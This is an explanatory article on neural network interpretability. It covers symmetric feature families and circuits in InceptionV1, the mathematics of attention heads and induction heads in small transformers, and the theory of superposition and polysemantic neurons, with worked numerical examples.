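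The symmetry is easiest to see in selected examples. For their diagram of the curve circuit, Olah and colleagues chose four detectors 90 degrees apart because these had especially clean weights. They warned that a description of a family may miss a neuron that is wired slightly differently from the others. Finding the families can also take a lot of work.

Rotation is only one form of the motif. Early layers contain copies of the same detector for different hues, and circle detectors of different sizes appear in different layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for snouts facing left and right, become more common.

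The weights can also create or remove a symmetry. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, take their input from neurons that detect fine or smooth texture regardless of direction. The same weight pattern, rotated, produces a detector for each direction. In another circuit, neurons that detect green beside purple in various directions feed a neuron that detects a green centre surrounded by purple, regardless of direction. The weights form the same pattern as in the high-low frequency circuit, with the inputs and outputs exchanged.

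To check whether they were right about which features come in rotated families, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet and forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. If they were right, the network should learn the same families. It did learn curve detectors, boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors in mixed3b, although its test accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it. This is better evidence than another example from InceptionV1 because the prediction could have failed, but the researchers still judged by eye which features were analogous.

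*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such symmetries. It proves that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, and that function determines the weights in a suitable sense, then some choice of weights computes the same function with layers that are also equivariant. A photograph classifier nearly meets the first condition for mirror images, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. There is less reason to expect it to treat an upside-down photograph the same way, so the theorem accounts for left and right snouts more directly than for ten orientations of curves.

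### Left and right dog heads

InceptionV1 recognises dog heads facing either left or right through a circuit that spans four layers. Over three of them, it has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored pathway for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons in the final layer take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. The simplest way to give the same answer for both directions would be to detect eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, which would not require separate pathways.

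Olah and colleagues called this pattern unioning over cases. Because each pathway inhibits the other, the circuit partly resembles an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. They were somewhat surprised that training could produce this solution.

The grids show where the heads have to be. In the final step, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions. A head detector covers a whole head, with the snout on one side, so offsetting the two kinds of head this way brings their snouts to the same point.

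There is less evidence for this circuit than for the curve circuit. *Zoom In* acknowledges more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. It also promises a later article testing the account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles in the series is about this circuit. Olah's experiment, which removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, supports part of the account but does not test the mutual inhibition or the alignment of the snouts.

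### Small weights and other gaps

Each neuron has far more inputs than anyone can inspect, and the group generally looked at the largest weights. Voss and colleagues asked how much of a neuron's behaviour the many small weights might explain, and answered, "We don't know". A single small weight has little effect, but hundreds could add up. They thought polysemantic neurons were a reason to suspect that the small weights did something important.

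They hoped that networks with few connections would remove the problem, but were unsure whether lessons from such networks would apply to ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) later took up the idea by training language models in which most weights are zero.

Another option was to summarise many weights with a few components. Two components, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture, account for much of the input to six of the high-low frequency detectors. But a component can mix unrelated things, and each neuron has its own components, so the results are hard to combine into a picture of the whole network.

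Some large and regular effects also lacked an explanation. Curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect the group called combing. The response might be useful, since wheels and clocks have such lines, or it might be a side effect of a shortcut in how the network builds curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* lists several hypotheses and favours none. Expanded weights across many layers often formed smooth shapes like diagrams of electron orbitals, and Voss and colleagues could not say what these meant.

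### Conditions for reading weights directly

The method depended on several properties of InceptionV1, some of which transformers lack. Most importantly, the neurons at both ends of a connection had to be individually meaningful. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately, and a positive weight might exist because of any one of them.

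The neurons also had to be in adjacent layers, or close enough that researchers could multiply the weights between them. Even then the method could fail, as with the boundary detector, where a single layer of ReLUs made a strong connection look like zero.

Convolutional weights were also easier to read because they are laid out in image space. A curve of positive weights looks like a curve, and a head detector has its positive weights on the side where the head belongs. This layout also provided a check on the names of the neurons, which a single number between two neurons can't do. If 3b:379 were not a curve detector, it would be a strange coincidence for its weights from early curve detectors to trace a curve of the right orientation.

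Reading the weights this way also required the connections to be the same for every input, so that a researcher could describe a grid of weights once without choosing an example. Only the activations differ between photographs, and they determine how much each connection contributes.

Researchers could tell from a weight's sign whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A positive weight could only raise the later neuron's summed input, and a negative weight could only lower it. If the earlier neuron could output −2, a weight of +0.5 would lower that sum by 1, so researchers would also need to know the neuron's activation.

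## Induction heads and the new mathematics for attention

Reading weights directly had worked in a convolutional network with ReLU neurons, but it was not guaranteed to work in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues thought the circuits approach needed significant rethinking because transformers have attention heads, which convolutional networks lack, and a residual stream with no privileged basis. Another reason was that attention scores are bilinear, meaning they depend on products of two inputs, whereas a neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum.

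"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" begins with transformers that have no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, usually with 12 heads in each. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, has 96 layers. The small models contain no neurons in the sense the circuits group had used, so any circuit in them has to connect something other than neurons.

### Rotating the residual stream

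Every component of a transformer multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix of weights to get its input. It multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it to the stream. Suppose somebody rotates the whole stream by a rotation matrix R, so that each vector x becomes Rx, and changes each input matrix W_in to W_in Rᵀ. The component then receives

(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

because RᵀR is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If every output matrix is also multiplied by R, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate of the stream holds a different number. For example, if the stream contains (1, 0) and a component's input weights are (2, 1), the component receives 2. A rotation by 90 degrees turns these into (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and the component still receives 2.

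The same trick fails inside a layer of ReLU neurons. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, the ReLU outputs (1, 0). Rotating the totals by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). The ReLU therefore singles out the neurons' own coordinates, while nothing in the stream singles out a particular set of coordinates.

Trained models seemed to contradict this. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found similar outliers in a 200-million-parameter model, in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. But the model did not depend on these outliers, since its loss (the measure of its prediction error) hardly changed when they rotated it after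 training. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these learned just as well without outliers in the stream.

They suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's past gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same small model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which lacks this scaling. They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a single fitted matrix. Rotating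 the coordinates changed Adam's result by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result by no more than rounding error.

The mathematical claim therefore holds for the architecture, but training can favour some coordinates. A coordinate isn't meaningful just because it is large, so researchers interpreting the stream still have to find its directions some other way.

### What an attention head computes

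Software usually joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which shows that each head adds a separate term to the residual stream. They could then study the heads one at a time.

Each head has four matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let xᵢ be the stream's vector at position i. The head computes a query W_Q xᵢ for the position that receives information (the destination) and a key W_K xⱼ for each position j that might supply it (a source). The score between them is the dot product of query and key:

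sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention, which adds up to 1 across all positions k up to and including i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then computes a value W_V xⱼ at each source, averages the values according to the attention, and multiplies the result by W_O:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

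Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps in an attention head's computation. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it moves from there. Real models also divide the attention scores by a constant, which can be absorbed into W_QK. In the small models, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. W_QK and W_OV are therefore 768×768 matrices, but a head can move only 64 independent numbers from one position to another.

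The score is bilinear, so doubling either xᵢ or xⱼ doubles it, and doubling both quadruples it. A weight in InceptionV1 connects one neuron to another, whereas an entry of W_QK describes how strongly a property at the destination and a property at the source together affect the destination's attention to the source.

### From stored weights to tables of tokens

W_QK and W_OV are still written in the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues solved this by multiplying each matrix by the token embedding or unembedding matrix on each side, so that the rows and columns of the result correspond to tokens.

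Let tᵢ be a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 for every other token. The embedding matrix W_E turns this into the starting vector, so xᵢ = W_E tᵢ, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits. In a model with one attention layer, the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying this sum by W_U gives

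logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

where h runs over the heads. The score for head h becomes tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E) tⱼ.

This is path expansion, which replaces a product of layers with a sum that has one term for each route through the model. The term W_U W_E is the direct path, which skips every head and can only capture how often one token follows another. Each remaining term is a route through one head. The matrices in brackets have a row and a column for every token. The query-key matrix gives how much each token attends to each other token, and the output-value matrix gives how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

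The softmax makes attention nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by imagining two runs of the model, recording the attention patterns on the first and holding them fixed on the second. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can study the output-value tables separately from where each head attends.

The same multiplication can connect any two components, however far apart they are. If W_out is the output matrix of an earlier component and W_in is the input matrix of a later one, W_in W_out contains the virtual weights between them. For example, if an earlier component adds (1, 0, 2) to the stream and a later one has input weights (0.5, 3, −1), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5. The expanded weights that Voss and colleagues used in InceptionV1 were approximate because they ignored the ReLUs in between. Virtual weights need a smaller correction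 for layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position. They cover only the direct effect, but the earlier component can also influence the later one through layers in between.

### Skip-trigrams and a predictable mistake

Combining the two tables for one head gives three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each consists of a source token, a destination token somewhere after it, and the token that comes next. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". Heads can also complete words that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes them. If " Ralph" with a space is one token but "Ralph" without one is "R" followed by "alph", a head can attend from "R" to the earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their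 capacity to this kind of copying.

The tables also show an error that the architecture forces on the model. A head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at". But apart from being scaled by attention, its output depends only on the source token. Suppose attending fully to "keep" adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 1.5 to that of "bay", and the attention is 0.6 from "in" and 0.5 from "at". After "in", the head adds 1.2 to "mind" and 0.9 to "bay". After "at", it adds 0.75 to "bay" and 1 to "mind". A single head therefore can't raise only the correct pairs. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables, although they chose their examples partly for interest.

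With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said they understood one-layer models the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. They knew what every entry meant, but nobody could hold all of them in mind.

### An induction head on a short text

Two attention layers make a different algorithm possible. When a token A appears for the second time, the model can find the token B that followed the first A and predict B. Elhage and colleagues call the head that does this an induction head.

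One layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A initially share no information, so a head cannot connect them by matching their embeddings. A head in the first layer must copy A's identity to B's position. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) calls this the previous-token head because it always attends one position back.

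This invented example uses the text "A B C A" and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each vector in the stream has nine numbers in three groups. The "own" group identifies the token at that position, with (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The "previous" and "prediction" groups are empty at first. The text begins with a start token whose vector is all zeros.

In the first layer, the previous-token head copies the "own" group from each position into the "previous" group one position later. The position of B now contains A in its "previous" group.

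In the second layer, the induction head's query is 5 times the "own" group at the last position, which gives (5, 0, 0). Its key at each position is the "previous" group. The table shows the resulting scores and attention.

| Token | Own | Previous | Score from the last A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.974 |
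| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is exp(5) / (exp(5) + 4), or about 0.974. The head's value is the "own" group, which identifies B at that position. If the head multiplies the averaged value by 5 and adds it to the "prediction" group, and the unembedding uses only that group, the logits are about 0.07 for A, 4.87 for B and 0.03 for C, so the model gives B a probability of about 98%.

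If the previous-token head is removed, every key is zero and the attention is 0.2 everywhere. The logits become 2, 1 and 1, so A now has the highest logit because it occurs most often. The attention pattern alone would not reveal this dependence on the previous-token head, because it shows that the induction head attends to B but not why. Gradients can miss it too, because when the attention is 0.974, a small increase in the score raises the attention by only 0.026 times that increase, even though removing the match cuts the attention to 0.2.

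The link between the two heads is K-composition, in which an earlier head contributes to a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the corresponding links through queries and values. When V-composition links two heads, their output-value matrices multiply into one, so the pair acts like a single extra head. Elhage and colleagues call such combinations virtual attention heads and found that they contributed little in the two-layer model.

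### How the heads showed up in the weights

Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 as

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the raised numbers label the heads and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Before that subtraction, the two heads in the example score 0.58. If the first head put its output in the "prediction" group instead, where the second head's key matrix does not use it, the score would be 0.

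In the two-layer model, this measure singled out one previous-token head in the first layer and several heads in the second. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, those second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next, as with the pieces that make up "Dursley".

The published diagram of these connections contained an error. The team's software reordered the matrices in a product to save time, which is valid for some calculations but not for the norm ‖W‖. The error emphasised the kind of composition that induction heads use and filtered out other kinds. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was just as important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism still held, but the model's circuit was more complicated than the paper had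 first shown.

### Random tokens and eigenvalues

A head's behaviour on a familiar paragraph is weak evidence for a general algorithm, because the head might have learned which tokens tend to follow each other. Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary three times. Training statistics could not help predict the sequence, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Like the synthetic curves used to study InceptionV1, this test separates the proposed cause from everything that normally accompanies it.

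The other check used only the weights. The mechanism requires the induction head to match a token with itself and then copy the token it attends to. In the invented example, the matching table W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E has 5 for each token paired with itself and 0 elsewhere, and the copying table W_U W_OV² W_E has the same entries. Real tables are too large and untidy to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them with eigenvalues.

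An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If an output-value table has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, along with many complex ones. But in the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had output-value tables with mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the entries.

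In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a large matrix product can have eigenvalues of any sign.

Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

```
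                      source 1   source 2
effect on token 1        -1          2
effect on token 2        -3          4
```

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet token 1 lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such cases but still treated the eigenvalues as strong evidence because they agreed with several other measures.

Neither check shows that the description covers everything the heads do. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* later tested more detailed hypotheses about the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. It identified which components and computations mattered, but did not give a fully specific or fully understandable account.

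### Whether this still counts as reading weights

One condition for reading weights in InceptionV1 was that the neurons at both ends be meaningful. An attention-only transformer doesn't need this, because the tables have tokens at both ends and nobody disputes what a token is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this to describing a function in a program by its arguments and return value, without working out its intermediate variables. He presents it as a special case that depends on the model being linear.

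Distance between layers is less of an obstacle than in InceptionV1, because virtual weights can connect layers through the residual stream without crossing a ReLU. The signs of the entries are also still readable, since a token is either present or absent and a positive entry therefore always raises a score or a logit. The size of a query-key entry is harder to judge, because adding the same amount to every score from a given destination leaves its attention unchanged. Entries for different destination tokens are therefore not directly comparable.

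The connections in a transformer are only partly fixed. The tables are the same for every text, but the attention between two positions also depends on every other token that could receive it.

Transformers also retain some of the spatial layout of convolutional weights. A head that always attends one position back works like the part of a convolution that covers the neighbouring position, and Elhage and colleagues show that attention can reproduce any convolution. A head might also attend to the previous verb, wherever it is. Weights in a transformer can therefore be grouped by head, much as those in InceptionV1 are grouped by relative position. But a table of tokens has no equivalent of the curve of positive weights that provided an independent check on the names of InceptionV1's neurons.

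On this evidence, weight reading did not fail in attention-only models. Researchers found K-composition and the "keep in bay" mistake by reading weights, and the results apply to every text, not only to a set of examples. The method is still in use, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis on the same token-to-token tables.

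However, a single entry can be misleading even when the tokens it connects are both clear. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined the direct path in a one-layer transformer that also had an MLP layer. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight can only make predictions worse. This probably happens because 4,096 tokens share a stream of 256 dimensions, so training can't set every entry in the table independently.

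The "utions" weight does little harm because other routes through the model outweigh it. Turner and colleagues had to run the model on text to discover this, because they couldn't tell from the weight's size. When they expanded the whole model in a similar way, its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss of 3.38 by about 0.01, whereas choosing which weights to remove by size worked far worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) suggests that weights of this kind may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole.

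The attention head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, trained so that few of them matter on any one input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, including those responsible for attending to the previous token. Reading one head's tables at a time would show only part of a computation spread across heads.

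### MLP layers and the limits of the method

Path expansion stops at an MLP layer because its nonlinear function prevents anyone from multiplying the matrices on either side. The most that researchers can do is expand up to a neuron and then start again from its output. In a one-layer model, the input to the neurons before the nonlinear function is

W_I W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (W_I W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

where W_I contains the neurons' input weights. The product W_I W_E lists how much each token excites or inhibits each neuron directly, and W_I W_OVʰ W_E lists how much it does so when head h attends to it. On the output side, W_U times the layer's output weights lists each neuron's effect on the logits. These tables are as easy to calculate as the earlier ones, but each now has a neuron at one end, and somebody has to work out what that neuron represents. In a deeper model, many connections have neurons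 at both ends, which is the situation the circuits group faced in InceptionV1.

Elhage and colleagues had reason to expect the old approach to work here, because an MLP layer has a privileged basis and its greater width should leave more room for each feature to have its own neuron. But they had trouble forming any hypothesis about what most neurons did. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

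They called this a major weakness of their work. MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so researchers can understand less than the remaining third through attention alone. Some circuits can still be understood this way. *Talking Heads* (2024) illustrates K-composition with a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2, which has MLP layers.

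MLP layers also changed how researchers identified induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered weights and eigenvalues much more complicated to analyse in large models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and must raise that token's logit. A head can pass this test without using the mechanism in the example, because induction heads can also work by a different algorithm in models that add position information to the residual stream.

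## A car feature among dog neurons and the theory of superposition

To read the weights in InceptionV1, the circuits group relied on neurons that each detect one thing, but they knew that some neurons detect more than one. Their standard example was 4e:55, a neuron in one of the later layers that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that these had something in common, because feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked to them like separate things.

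Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and a path that includes a third such neuron has 125 possible readings.

Researchers could work around a few neurons like this. But Cammarata recalls in his 2026 essay that the group at first found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. They hoped to either "unfold" a network into one with pure features or train networks that never develop such neurons.

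### The car circuit

Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of the patch it covers and windows at the top. In the next layer, its output goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another car detector.

The network already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed cars with dogs, so the mixing can't be explained by a failure to learn to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and they called the phenomenon superposition. They believed that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so a later layer can work out which was present, and the layer in between doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

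In an invented example of superposition, neurons A, B and C each detect one kind of dog, and a car activates all three. In a later layer, one neuron recovers the car and another recovers the first kind of dog.

| Picture | A | B | C | Later car neuron: max(0, A + B + C − 2) | Later neuron for dog A: max(0, A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
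| Dog C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three neurons now represent four features. The drawback appears in the last row, where a picture of all three dogs is indistinguishable from a picture of a car. If pictures of all three dogs together are rare, this ambiguity does little harm to the network's performance.

Larger layers have much more room for this. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

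The 2020 account requires something in a later layer to respond to the combination of A, B and C, because otherwise the car has not been stored in any useful sense. Olah and colleagues showed the car signal spreading out, but not a later neuron that recovers it.

### A network whose features are known

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. Nobody has a list of the true features in a network like InceptionV1 to compare with its neurons, so the researchers built small networks and invented the features themselves.

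The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise it is a random value between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity, and a high S means that features seldom occur. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. The same weights are used to compress the features and to recover them, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the loss

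L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, which is zero only if the active features have directions at right angles to Wᵢ.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a linear network the interference from an extra feature always outweighs the benefit. With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five of them, and the less important features began to share dimensions first.

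Sparsity matters because the ReLU can remove much of the interference when only one feature is active. When features are rare enough, nearly every input has at most one active feature. If only feature j is active, the interference on feature i is (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ. Negative interference does no harm, because the ReLU turns it into 0. A negative constant bᵢ can also remove small positive interference, although it lowers the correct outputs too. Most of the remaining damage occurs when several features are active together, which happens less often as the sparsity S rises.

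### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. Without the ReLU, the first output would be (0.8, −0.8), with −0.8 for the second feature instead of 0. When both features occur and the first is larger, they partly cancel, so the network outputs a reduced value for the first and 0 for the second. If the two values are equal, both outputs are 0.

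If each of the two features occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them, or one input in 10,000. Exactly one feature occurs in 1.98% of inputs, and neither occurs in 98.01%. So among the inputs that contain at least one feature, about one in 200 contains both and goes wrong.

The alternative is W = (1, 0), which gives the first feature the whole dimension and ignores the second. Suppose each feature occurs with probability p and both have an importance of 1. Ignoring the second feature gives a squared error of x₂² whenever it occurs. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average squared error, or loss, is p/3. With W = (1, −1), errors arise only when both features occur. If t is the smaller of the two values, each output is too low by t, so the squared errors add up to 2t². The average of t² is 1/6, so the loss is p²/3. At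 a frequency of 1%, the loss from ignoring the second feature is therefore 100 times the loss from sharing the dimension.

Sharing loses its advantage when features are common. A network that ignores the second feature can use its constant to output the feature's average value, p/2, which reduces the loss to p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the loss from sharing, p²/3, once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The threshold falls to 16% if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, because errors in the first feature still count in full. These thresholds would shift somewhat if the network with W = (1, −1) could also adjust its constants.

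At the threshold, the best weights jump straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. To test this, they trained ten networks at each of many settings, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and its frequency from 100% down to 1%. They dropped the network with the highest loss at each setting and averaged the rest. The results showed the same sharp boundaries as their calculations, between settings where the network ignores the feature, gives it its own dimension, or makes it share one.

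### Five features in two dimensions

With two dimensions and five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, the features' directions form a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, neighbours are 72° apart and have an interference of cos 72° = 0.309, while the others are 144° apart and have an interference of cos 144° = −0.809.

Suppose feature 1 occurs alone with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

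(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers but leaves false signals of 0.309 for features 2 and 5. Lengthening the directions and adding a constant of about −0.45 would give exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but these changes would also reduce a true value of 0.5 to about 0.28. The trained networks therefore ended up with a small negative constant and slightly longer directions.

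Two features occurring at once cause more trouble, and how much depends on which two they are. With directions of length 1 and no constant, neighbours 1 and 2 each come out at 1.309, which is too high, but the right pair still has the highest outputs. If features 1 and 3 occur together, each comes out at only 0.191, while feature 2, which is absent, has the strongest output at 0.618.

When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, the directions of the other four moved towards its own. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs, each like the (1, −1) case.

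They found similar shapes in a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, using a measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. A feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. As they varied the sparsity, the scores clustered at these and similar fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. They suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

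The experiment proves that training can produce superposition when the conditions favour it, but it doesn't show whether InceptionV1 meets those conditions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy model's loss rewards the recovery of every feature, whereas a classifier's training rewards only the right category. The toy model also has a built-in step that recovers the features, while in InceptionV1 somebody has to find that step. The hidden numbers h do not pass through a ReLU, so this version of the model has no neurons in its hidden layer and resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of InceptionV1.

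### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Some features would then have to share neurons, which would explain the polysemanticity observed in individual neurons, although that observation does not prove superposition.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possibilities. The simplest is that features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both features activate the first neuron, so it looks polysemantic, even though there are only as many features as neurons. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would separate the features.

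Another possibility is that the network represents features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron's output of 1 could mean a cat and an output of 2 could mean a car. The last possibility is that the network builds its representation from parts that are not themselves features. Two neurons could distinguish four animals with the codes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so each neuron would be active for two animals that may have nothing in common.

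Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues called this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). In their toy model, every feature starts with small random weights to every neuron. Training favours sparse solutions, so the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature gradually takes that feature over. Sometimes the same neuron takes over two features. If their weights have opposite signs, the ReLU keeps the features from interfering, as it does with W = (1, −1), and training does little to move them to separate neurons.

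Two features can land on the same neuron even when neurons outnumber features. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron. About five pairs would therefore share a neuron, roughly half of them with opposite signs.

If polysemantic neurons result from a shortage of neurons, a wider layer should have fewer of them for the same features, and none once every feature can have its own neuron. If they arise by chance, some should remain in layers much wider than that, and retraining from a different random start should pair different features. Chance explains the car circuit less well than it explains 4e:55, because the car signal spread over several neurons and a coincidence would more likely involve only one.

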